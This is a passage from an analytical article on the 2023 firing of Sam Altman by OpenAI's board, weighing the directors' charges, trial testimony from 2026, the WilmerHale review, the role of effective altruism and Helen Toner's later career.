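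An anonymous critic on X accused Toner of a more direct contradiction. During the crisis she had told executives that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, but on the podcast she said that the directors, like many others, had not wanted the company to fall apart. Marcus replied that the critic had confused what the directors preferred with what the charter might require of them in the worst case. He also pointed out that they gave up their seats rather than let the company collapse. That suggests she did not invent the preference afterward, though it does not make her remark to the executives any wiser.

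McCauley's position is harder to compare over time, because the joint essay was her main public statement in these months. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the essay did not include the allegation that Altman had misrepresented McCauley's views about Toner. McCauley was best placed to say publicly that she had never wanted Toner removed, but in May 2024 she still left that to unnamed sources in the press.

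## How well do their charges against Altman stand up?

Two years after Toner and McCauley's essay in The Economist, the federal jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard their charges in video depositions, Toner's on 6 May 2026 and McCauley's the next day. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, according to The Mendocino Voice, and said the directors had heard that other people at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty. Altman testified on 12 May that he disagreed with the witnesses who had described him as dishonest. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board.

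If no single incident caused the firing, the directors' case depends on how many of their allegations are well supported. In some incidents Altman allegedly withheld information, so it matters what the directors were entitled to know. In others he allegedly said something false, which is harder to prove because it requires evidence of both what he said and what he knew at the time. For example, nobody has produced his exact words about McCauley and Toner's seat. So far the evidence that he withheld information from the board is much stronger than the evidence that he lied to it.

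### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner's complaint about ChatGPT is the best supported of the charges. She testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media and that this did not surprise her: "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

Zilis, still a director at the time, gave similar evidence. She said the board had objected to a release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reported, and that she had raised concerns about Altman internally in "a couple of instances". She now works for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, so she is not a neutral witness. But Altman's 2024 reply, that he had discussed release plans with the board, could be true even if nobody had told the directors that a chatbot was coming out that week.

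In this complaint, "the board" loosely refers to the six directors who did not work at OpenAI. The other three, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, presumably knew what the company was about to release.

OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT was only a research preview is a reasonable explanation for not calling a board meeting. Chief executives do not clear every product with their directors, and the launch may have looked routine in November 2022. The defence is weaker as a reason for not emailing the directors, since they had an unusual duty to watch how the company released its technology and an email would have taken a few minutes.

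Still, this is poor evidence of deceit. Altman could not have hoped to hide a public website from his own directors, and they found out almost as soon as everyone else. The incident suggests that he did not think much about the board or did not want its opinion, and either would support Toner's charge of "resistance of board oversight".

### The Startup Fund

Toner was right that Altman, rather than OpenAI, owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI changed this only in 2024, after he had returned as chief executive. Her further claim on The TED AI Show, that he kept presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, is harder to check.

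In a more detailed account, Hagey, of *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that the independent directors began asking questions after a director overheard someone at a dinner party in the summer of 2023 talking about who would get the fund's profits. She wrote that OpenAI's executives first told them Altman owned the fund for tax reasons, and later said he had set it up that way because it was faster and that the arrangement was temporary. OpenAI said he earned no fees or profits from the fund.

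If OpenAI is right about the fees, Altman could own the fund without gaining anything from it. Whoever controls a venture fund normally takes a yearly fee and a share of the profits, but can waive both. Owning a fund that invests in other companies is also different from owning a stake in OpenAI. His statement that he had no financial interest in OpenAI might therefore have been true, at least in a narrow sense.

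But the directors had good reasons to want to know who owned the fund. The owner could decide which start-ups received money under OpenAI's name, and those start-ups might expect other favours from the company. OpenAI's rules also barred directors with a financial stake from some votes. A director who presents himself as disinterested should disclose an arrangement that could make others doubt him, even if he thinks the doubt is unfounded.

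The change of explanation probably did more damage than the ownership. Both reasons could be true, since people set up companies for several reasons, and the executives who gave the first one may not have known the whole story. But to directors who were already suspicious, the second reason would have looked like a new excuse to replace one that had failed.

What Altman said about his interests is still unclear. Minutes or a conflict-of-interest form would help, because companies usually ask directors to list outside interests in writing. If Altman filled in such a form and left out the fund, the charge would be much stronger. When OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it was keeping him, it also announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. That may mean the new directors found the old policy inadequate, though a board in their position would probably have tightened its rules anyway.

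### What Altman said about safety reviews

Given the purpose of OpenAI's board, Toner's most serious charge is that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". She said this made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working.

The best example is Hagey's story of the three additions to GPT-4, because Toner could compare a specific statement by Altman with what the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved. But the public has only Hagey's account, and neither Altman's statement nor the DSB's paperwork has come out. Altman may have confused an informal nod from colleagues with formal approval. That would be careless rather than dishonest, but a board still has a problem if it can't rely on its chief executive's word about safety approvals.

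The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is better in one respect, because a witness described her own conversation with Altman under oath. Murati testified that he told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the DSB. A lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, and she answered "no", as Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

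Murati can report what Altman claimed the lawyers had told him, but only they can confirm whether they said it. Hagey writes that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said it. Sutskever's memo identifies the lawyer as Jason Kwon. If Kwon confirmed his denial under oath, Altman's statement would be hard to regard as true, although Altman might still have misunderstood him.

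Sutskever cannot independently corroborate Murati's account, because he admitted that his knowledge of the matter was second-hand. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he could not remember Kwon's title at the time, and he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". His memo does give Murati's testimony some support, because it includes her screenshots.

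The accusation the jury heard also went further than Murati's. She says Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion to her. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo asked David Schizer, his expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

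Schizer's opinion is sensible but does not help establish the facts, because he took them from Molo. Murati could also be right and Molo wrong. Altman might have misquoted Kwon to her, and someone might then have sent the model through the DSB after all because she had checked.

OpenAI has usually replied by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the firing, but that finding doesn't settle whether Altman's statements were accurate. At trial, according to press reports, Altman responded with a general denial of dishonesty.

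### The test in India

Hagey also writes that before the public release of GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on users in India without first getting the DSB's approval, and nobody told OpenAI's board. An employee asked one of the independent directors about the test in a hallway as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

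Evidence from outside the board supports the first half of this story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had run such a test without the DSB's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that it had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand. Companies don't withdraw such denials lightly, so there is little reason to doubt that the DSB's procedure failed.

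The case against Altman personally is weaker. Microsoft ran the test, and a partner's lapse is not in itself evidence that OpenAI's chief executive was dishonest. He is open to criticism if he knew about the test during the meeting and said nothing. He had probably heard about it, since an employee knew enough to raise it in the hallway, but that does not prove he had. Even if he knew, he may have thought the matter too small for the board, or intended to raise it once he had the facts.

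If he did know, not telling the board was worse than not telling it about ChatGPT. No one has shown that OpenAI had a rule requiring directors to be told about each product launch. But the DSB existed to review models before people outside OpenAI and Microsoft used them, and this was an early test of whether Microsoft would respect it. OpenAI's directors could hardly judge how well the arrangement worked without knowing that Microsoft had skipped the review.

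### Setting executives against one another

The charge that Altman misled his executives and set them against each other has the most witnesses. Murati testified that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and pitted executives against one another. Asked whether she had found him candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023, she said, "Not always." Sutskever confirmed to the jury that he had written the memo in which he blamed Altman's conduct for a loss of trust and productivity.

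Murati's evidence carries weight because she did not want the firing it helped to bring about. She said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which a witness trying to justify the firing would not have said. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to criticize OpenAI, but her complaints are much older than her company.

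The examples in Sutskever's memo are uneven. Under "pitting people against each other", he listed a conflict between Murati and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He had heard about it from Murati. Another example concerned Daniela's brother Dario, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he blamed Altman for what Dario wanted, Sutskever said he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

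That is a complaint about indecision. A chief executive who leaves two senior people uncertain about who is in charge can do a lot of harm, and both may end up feeling deceived. But indecision falls short of lying, and anyone who read only the memo's heading would have expected something worse.

Sutskever's account of the conflicting things Altman told him and Pachocki is stronger, because he was directly involved. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he had perceived this as lying, but Sutskever's own lawyer cut off the exchange before he could answer. The question was reasonable, because Altman might have changed his mind between the two conversations, or been so vague that each man heard what he hoped to hear.

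Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* later collected far more evidence of this kind. They spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself many times. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found no "smoking gun", only an accumulation of small, detailed patterns. Farrow said most of their sources could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Some colleagues recalled, for example, that he had apparently claimed to be a champion ping-pong player and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman told the reporters the claim was probably a joke.

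A hundred interviews are impressive, but the number alone does not settle much, because people in a small industry repeat each other's stories and Altman's rivals have an interest in spreading them. Farrow and Marantz investigated some widely repeated allegations about Altman's private life, found no evidence for them, and found that rivals had been promoting them. This is a reason for caution about even widely repeated claims about him. The two reporters' willingness to reject unsupported stories also makes them more credible when they conclude that the concerns about his honesty have substance.

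Farrow's explanation is milder than the memo's. He thinks Altman senses what the person he is talking to wants and says he wants it too. Altman partly supported this account, telling the reporters that he was a people pleaser, that this had led to some problems, and that he had changed over time.

This would explain much of what Murati and Sutskever described without requiring a plan to deceive anyone. It would be only a limited defence, because directors who need an honest answer about a safety review are no better off if the chief executive is being kind when he tells them what they want to hear. But the motive affects how bad the conduct looks, and whether a blunt warning might have improved it. Farrow said that some of the critics he interviewed called Altman sociopathic, while others saw only dysfunctional management. The two groups could accept every incident in the memo and still disagree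 about whether to fire him.

### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale is the only outside body known to have examined these charges with access to OpenAI's records. OpenAI says the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. The review focused on the firing but also covered management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board or that the firm identified itself.

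The figures show that the review was serious, but they are less informative than they look, because a document can be a one-line message and lawyers can search thousands of those in a day. Sutskever said the firm interviewed him, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had any reason to question the investigation's integrity, he said he had been too removed from it to judge.

OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review is more favourable to Toner and McCauley than the company's later statements suggest. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The firm therefore accepted that the directors' real reason for firing Altman was that they thought he had not been candid.

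It is much less clear whether WilmerHale thought they were right about him. The summary attributes the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors, which could have resulted from lies, misunderstandings or unreasonable suspicion. The summary does not mention ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, the DSB or India by name.

The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not fill this gap. The directors did not need to be obliged to fire him, and the phrase covers everything from blameless conduct to serious misconduct that a forgiving board might overlook. WilmerHale may have found no lies to the board, as some readers have inferred on the grounds that lies would have required dismissal. But few rules ever force a board to dismiss a chief executive, and a careful lawyer could have written the same sentence after finding several lies.

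Toner and McCauley's complaint about the unpublished report matters because the full findings could have cleared this up. OpenAI may have had good reasons for withholding them. Witnesses speak more freely if they expect confidentiality, Murati was still running the company's technology, and a detailed report would have helped anyone who wanted to sue. But OpenAI could still have published a page or two on each main charge, without names, to explain what Altman had told the directors and whether it was accurate.

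Outsiders have to trust the judgement of the people who commissioned the review. The special committee endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Bret Taylor said the directors had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". Their judgement carries some weight because they had seen evidence that the public has not. But they also had a company to run, and its staff had nearly walked out when the previous board fired Altman.

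On the same day, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The former directors might well have wanted one in 2023, when they were getting their information from a senior executive who was afraid of being found out.

### What the jury decided

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without resolving any of this. After deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously decided that Musk had waited too long to sue, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The limit was three years. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune (2026).

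Musk argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had set out to "steal a charity" after persuading him to donate $38 million, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). His claims against them were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jury found that both came too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. They also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business.

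The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow it, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

OpenAI won the case, but the verdict isn't evidence for or against the firing. Musk had three years to sue and did so in 2024, so the argument was about what he knew, or should have known, by 2021. Toner and McCauley's dispute with Altman came to a head in 2023, so the jurors could reach their verdict without deciding whether they believed what either woman had said.

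A verdict on the merits would not have established whether their charges were true either. Neither woman was a party to the suit, and nobody asked the court to rule on whether the board should have dismissed Altman. Their evidence came in because it bore on whether OpenAI's leaders had respected the charity's mission. Sutskever's lawyer disputed even that connection, objecting repeatedly during his deposition that the board's process had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyer replied that a magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. A jury could have decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission without deciding whether Altman was honest.

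The trial improved the evidence. Before it, most of the charges rested on unnamed sources and on what Toner had told a podcast. Since then, Toner, McCauley, Murati, Sutskever and Zilis have all testified under oath, and Altman has replied in front of a jury. But Musk wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's leadership, so his lawyers chose their questions more to build a general picture of dishonesty than to establish who had told whom what about the DSB.

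| Charge | Best evidence for it | Reply | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Testimony of Toner and Zilis | Altman: it was a research preview, and he had discussed release plans with the board | Whether he should have told them about the launch |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | He did own it, until 2024 | OpenAI: it was temporary and he earned nothing from it | What he told directors about his interests |
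| He gave inaccurate accounts of safety reviews | Murati's testimony about the legal team's supposed clearance | Altman: a general denial of dishonesty | What Kwon told him, and whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB |
| The board was not told of an unreviewed GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft's acknowledgement that the test took place | No specific reply from Altman is known | Whether he knew about it at the time |
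| He misled executives and set them against one another | Testimony of Murati and Sutskever | Altman: he is honest, though he has been a people pleaser | Whether he meant to deceive them |

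## Did effective altruism drive the decision?

By the time Altman returned to OpenAI, several investors and commentators had blamed his firing on effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, who calls himself OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism "and its misapplication" could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared the affair to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known followers. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud two weeks before Altman's firing, so many people were ready to think badly of the movement.

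The argument that effective altruism drove the decision is stronger than some of this language suggests. Two of the four directors who signed Altman's dismissal had ties to a movement in which many people believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Toner had just published a paper criticising the release of ChatGPT and praising Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. After the firing, she told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. On this view, Toner and McCauley thought Altman was moving too fast and used his alleged dishonesty as a pretext, or at least would have forgiven it in a more cautious chief executive.

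The Daily Beast opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* concluded that the firing "was not about misconduct; it was about ideology". It extended the argument to Sutskever, who had reportedly burned a wooden effigy representing "unaligned" AI. It also pointed to Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, who had said he would cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two.

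In the week of the firing, an OpenAI spokesman told the news site VentureBeat that none of the directors were effective altruists. The Daily Beast rightly rejected this. McCauley helped govern one of effective altruism's central charities, and Toner had spoken at several of the movement's conferences.

Other critics exaggerated the connection. Orlowski (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* that the board "consists of EA enthusiasts" and could destroy the company if it strayed from the movement's principles. But Altman and Brockman were on the board until the firing, and OpenAI's charter committed the directors to humanity rather than to effective altruism.

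### The Anthropic connection

OpenAI's lawyers pursued the narrower suspicion that Toner had a conflict of interest involving Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, and he said he had "vague knowledge of that". He associated Holden Karnofsky with Open Philanthropy, and confirmed that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei and that she and her brother Dario worked at Anthropic. Eddy then asked about Toner's paper.

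Eddy later asked Sutskever whether Anthropic had contacted any OpenAI director in November 2023. He said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive. The order of Eddy's questions suggested that Toner had voted to fire Altman to help Anthropic, though Eddy did not ask him that in these exchanges.

The connections are real. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and had replaced Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky did not join Anthropic's staff until 2025.

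The claim that any of this influenced Toner's vote is an inference. Supporting it would require evidence that she discussed Altman's removal with Karnofsky or the Amodeis beforehand, or that she expected Anthropic to benefit. No testimony or document made public so far appears to show either. Her connection to Anthropic ran through a former employer, its co-founder and his wife. A colleague could reasonably be curious about that, but it is a much weaker tie than owning shares in a competitor or being married to its president.

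The other directors also had reason to know about the connection when Toner joined, since Karnofsky had left because of it. If OpenAI had thought any association with Karnofsky disqualified a director, it could have chosen someone else.

D'Angelo arguably had a more direct conflict of interest, because Quora's chat service, Poe, used Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. That does not prove that he voted to fire Altman for commercial reasons, but people who infer Toner's motives from her connections should be at least as suspicious of D'Angelo's.

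### The other two votes

Toner and McCauley could not have fired Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom had a known role in effective altruism.

Sutskever's fear of dangerous AI does not explain much by itself, because Altman had also expressed concern about the risks, as The Daily Beast acknowledged. Sutskever, who started the effort to remove Altman, had been considering it for at least a year, had at one point supported removing Toner from the board, and firmly opposed the merger with Anthropic. He therefore seems unlikely to have been part of an effective altruist plot to help Anthropic.

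The best evidence that Sutskever acted out of concern for safety is his answer to employees after the firing. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, he said the directors had acted to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity. Some employees took this to mean that the company was moving too fast. It could equally have meant that the board could not do its job under a chief executive it did not trust. The directors would have appealed to the mission whatever their reason for dismissing Altman.

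D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Moskovitz, the movement's main funder, and sat on the board of Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded. But he also had his own reasons to distrust Altman, according to extracts from Toner's deposition that Heath published.

Toner said that Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo's conflict of interest over Poe had grown too large for him to stay. She was surprised, because the directors had recently agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models, and Quora was not doing that. Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's position as both a customer and a director caused communication problems.

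Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman either hadn't had the conversation or hadn't used it to try to solve the problem. She thought he and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had become more active in overseeing the company.

D'Angelo also started the board's questions about the OpenAI Startup Fund, after founders and investors at a dinner asked him how it worked. He had reason to worry about who owned a fund that used OpenAI's name, whatever he believed about AI catastrophe. This is mostly Toner's account of his experience, though, and D'Angelo appears to have said little in public about the reasons for his vote.

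### Was it about safety after all?

Several people who spoke to the directors or for the company denied that the firing was about safety. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the firing was not a response to "anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". After becoming interim chief executive, Shear wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". He also said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

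Lightcap's denial is weak evidence of what the directors were thinking, because he was still trying to find out their reasons. Shear's is stronger, because he said he had checked those reasons before accepting the job. He also wanted AI development to slow down, so the directors could safely have told him if they had fired Altman for going too fast. Shear had a reason to reassure investors and staff in public, but he could have done that without ruling out a safety dispute so firmly.

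Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang reportedly turned the job down before the directors chose Shear. Neither was known for wanting to slow AI down, which makes the choice of Shear look less ideological.

Toner also denied at the time that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work. A director accused of ideological motives would probably deny them either way, so it is more useful to look at what the directors complained about. In her deposition, McCauley agreed with a lawyer that six matters had contributed to the firing:

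| Matter | Directly about AI safety? | About what Altman said or failed to tell people? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's alleged foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Yes | No |
| His statement that three additions to GPT-4 had safety approval | Yes | Yes |
| The undisclosed test of GPT-4 in India | Yes | Yes |
| The launch of ChatGPT without telling the board | No | Yes |
| His alleged remark that McCauley wanted Toner to leave | No | Yes |
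| His statement that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review | Yes | Yes |

Four of these matters directly concerned safety, so safety seems to have had something to do with the firing. But five concerned Altman's candour, and none was a complaint that OpenAI was developing AI too quickly. The list also leaves out his efforts to raise money for a new chip company, which Platformer thought might clash with a mission of cautious development. The lawyer chose the items and may have left others out, but a board that wanted to slow OpenAI down would probably have said more about its pace.

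The dispute over new directors comes closest to supporting the claim that effective altruism drove the decision. According to Heath, the board considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to the deadlock and generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience. McCauley said that the failure to add independent directors and a safety specialist "exacerbated our concerns".

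Altman could reasonably have worried that another director from Open Philanthropy's circle would side with Toner and McCauley. But a board responsible for the safe development of AGI could obviously use a director who studied AI safety, and the independent directors had good reason to resist candidates who might owe their seats to the chief executive.

### A higher standard of honesty

More plausibly, concern about AI risk made Toner and McCauley less willing to tolerate inaccurate answers. At an ordinary software company, a chief executive who wrongly says a product has passed an internal review might get a reprimand. A director who thinks later versions could be catastrophic would take the same mistake much more seriously, because she needs to know whether she can trust the reviews before a dangerous version arrives.

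McCauley's testimony fits this explanation. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she was concerned that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for its unusual structure to work. Toner's testimony also suggests that she took safety seriously but did not think OpenAI's work was out of control. Field and Lopatto report that she compared making AI models to alchemy, because nobody had a clear way to test their safety, but said that the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She probably would not have volunteered that improvement if she were trying to justify the firing on safety grounds.

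But a director did not have to be an effective altruist to hold Altman to this standard. Given the board's purpose, any conscientious director would have needed accurate information about safety reviews. Effective altruism may help explain why Toner and McCauley took their duties so seriously, but OpenAI had defined those duties itself.

Some of their objections also had little to do with AI. Toner testified that Altman wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, who had left the board to run for president, while still expecting him to return as a director. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman it seemed very inappropriate, and he did not go ahead. Toner called the idea a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". A director of any company might have objected to the chief executive giving that much money to someone who was supposed to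 supervise him.

A high standard of honesty does not excuse the weak investigation. If Toner and McCauley thought OpenAI's leadership might affect all of humanity, they had reason to check Sutskever's claims more carefully.

### Rivalry, jealousy and control of the board

Kevin Scott of Microsoft gave a different explanation in an email to colleagues on the Sunday after the firing. In the email, printed in full in *Why Sam Altman was fired*, he traced the affair to two grievances of Sutskever's. The first was that OpenAI's researchers competed with its product teams for staff and graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and more of both went to products after ChatGPT succeeded. Scott also thought Sutskever was hurt when Altman promoted Jakub Pachocki, who had worked for Sutskever and was making progress on a problem Sutskever had failed to solve.

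But Scott also thought Sutskever's pitch had succeeded partly because two directors were "effective altruism folks" who wanted unlimited money to build AGI-like systems "just to study and ponder". He added that none of the directors had enough experience of running things.

The email is useful because Scott wrote it during the crisis, but he did not attend the directors' discussions. He called his account Microsoft's "best understanding" of events, and he was helping a colleague prepare a timeline while the company was trying to get Altman back. He was also wrong about at least one director, because D'Angelo ran Quora.

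Sutskever may well have resented Pachocki's promotion. But the email suggests that the promotion was fairly recent, and his doubts about Altman were much older. Scott also does not mention Murati's complaints. Rivalry could explain why Sutskever was more willing to act, but not why Murati was unhappy or why D'Angelo was asking about the Startup Fund.

Nadella also said there may have been some "jealousies" when he testified in May 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. This sounds like a guess in the fuller account in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, where he said that there must have been some jealousy or miscommunication but that the directors had given him no details. He had also received Scott's email, so his suspicion may not be independent of Scott's.

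Control of the board better explains the timing. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), Gwern argued that Altman could have turned Toner's removal into a permanent majority, so the directors had reason to act first. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told The New Yorker that Altman had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board.

Effective altruism may have contributed to Altman's firing even if Toner and McCauley never acted on its behalf, a possibility its critics did not emphasise. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives, in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, discussed cutting the company's ties to the movement, and that one of them worried about the press describing them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Bankman-Fried's conviction had made the association embarrassing. If the report is right, Toner's links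 to the movement gave the executives another reason to want her gone, and their effort to remove her then hastened Altman's firing.

### How effective altruists reacted

People in the movement began arguing online about the firing almost at once. Some were pleased because they assumed the board had stopped Altman from taking OpenAI in a dangerous direction. Others expected the movement to get the blame and wanted to see evidence before defending anyone.

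Criticism of the directors grew when Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and the staff threatened to leave. Some effective altruists thought the directors had skipped steps that boards of large companies normally take, such as warning major partners and giving staff a convincing reason for the firing. One wanted anyone who knew Toner or McCauley to ask them to reconsider. Another called the affair a second Bankman-Fried scandal. That was unfair, because Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers and nobody was accusing the two directors of taking money.

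Their defenders said it was too early to judge and that Sutskever had probably started the process, as he later testified. They argued that the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its valuation. Some also denied that Toner and McCauley owed the movement an explanation, since effective altruists had not elected them. A few wondered whether losing influence inside OpenAI might help by pushing the movement to oppose AI companies openly and bringing it closer to public opinion.

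These comments show that the movement had no agreed position on the firing, but not what most effective altruists thought, because they came from people who chose to post, many of them anonymously. When Altman's return was announced, members argued about whether to describe the settlement as effective altruists losing their seats. Some thought this made a dispute over governance sound tribal, while others said it was simply true.

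## What happened to their careers and reputations?

Toner lost her seat on OpenAI's board but kept her job at CSET, and within two years she was running it. McCauley has said little in public, and her later career is much harder to follow. Opinion of both women improved after May 2024, when safety researchers left OpenAI and its treatment of former staff became public. This was mostly because more people came to think they had been right about Altman, but even their defenders rarely argue that they handled the firing well.

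### Toner's rise at CSET

In the months after the firing, Toner went back to fairly ordinary think-tank work. She helped write a three-part introduction to large language models, which CSET published in March 2024, and an article on how government agencies buy AI systems. At the 2024 TED conference, she spoke about making AI policy when nobody knows how the technology will develop.

In September 2024, TIME put Toner on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Billy Perrigo's entry, *Helen Toner* (2024), described her as "formerly obscure" and said policymakers around the world now listened to her. Toner told Perrigo that more senior officials had asked for her views that year than in any previous year. She was reluctant to discuss OpenAI, having "suffered fierce backlash" for what she had already said.

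Before the firing, Toner was little known to the general public but better known in Washington. In June 2019 she had testified on Chinese AI before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The firing made her famous among people who did not follow Chinese AI, but she already had the expertise that officials wanted.

Toner became CSET's interim executive director on 2 September 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick. Joel Hellman, the dean of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, said she had been "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up", according to CSET. Her title was still interim when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026. CSET now lists her as executive director, so her permanent appointment seems to have come later. She also testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025, where she recommended ways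 to improve security and transparency at the companies building the most advanced AI.

Toner's official biography mentions her old job at Open Philanthropy but not her two years on OpenAI's board. Interviewers almost always bring up her time on the board. Rob Wiblin did when he introduced her on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in November 2025, and he also called CSET possibly the most influential think tank working on AI and security. Wiblin is a friendly judge, because 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism and was part of Effective Ventures while McCauley helped govern it. But the invitations from both houses of Congress suggest that Toner's part in the firing did her little harm in Washington.

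### What she has argued for

Toner writes a newsletter called Rising Tide and often comments in the press on AI companies, Chinese technology and military AI. She has kept to the view she and McCauley took in The Economist, that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, but has been cautious about what governments should do. In 2024 she told TIME that she was not endorsing any particular bill. She wanted governments to experiment with different rules and change those that did not work.

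By September 2025 Toner was concentrating on transparency. In Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), she said that people who disagree about much of AI policy can agree that the public should know more about what the leading companies are doing. She said Congress could start by calling executives to testify about what they are building, how they test it, how quickly it is improving, and which risks they measure.

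This would be cheap and would not need a new law. It depends on executives giving straight answers, which Toner says Altman did not give his own board. But a congressional hearing has some advantages over a board meeting, because knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime and outsiders can compare public testimony with whatever comes out later.

Toner thought it was useful for AI companies to hire more staff in Washington, because the companies understand the technology and can tell officials when a proposal is unrealistic. But she said that their interests differ from the public's, and that their policy teams often describe the technology differently from their researchers and engineers. A committee that followed her advice might therefore want to question some researchers as well as policy staff.

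Some of her concerns are far from the catastrophic risks usually associated with effective altruism. She told Axios that relationships with AI companions had become one of the biggest risks, though policy experts had until recently been embarrassed to discuss them. She wanted lawmakers to consider the benefits of these products as well as the worst cases.

Toner is also wary of simple claims about a race with China. She doubts that Chinese leaders are as convinced as the leading American companies that AGI is close. When Wiblin asked about an OpenAI press release that called a data-centre deal with the United Arab Emirates a win for democracy, she answered, "It certainly looks cynical to me."

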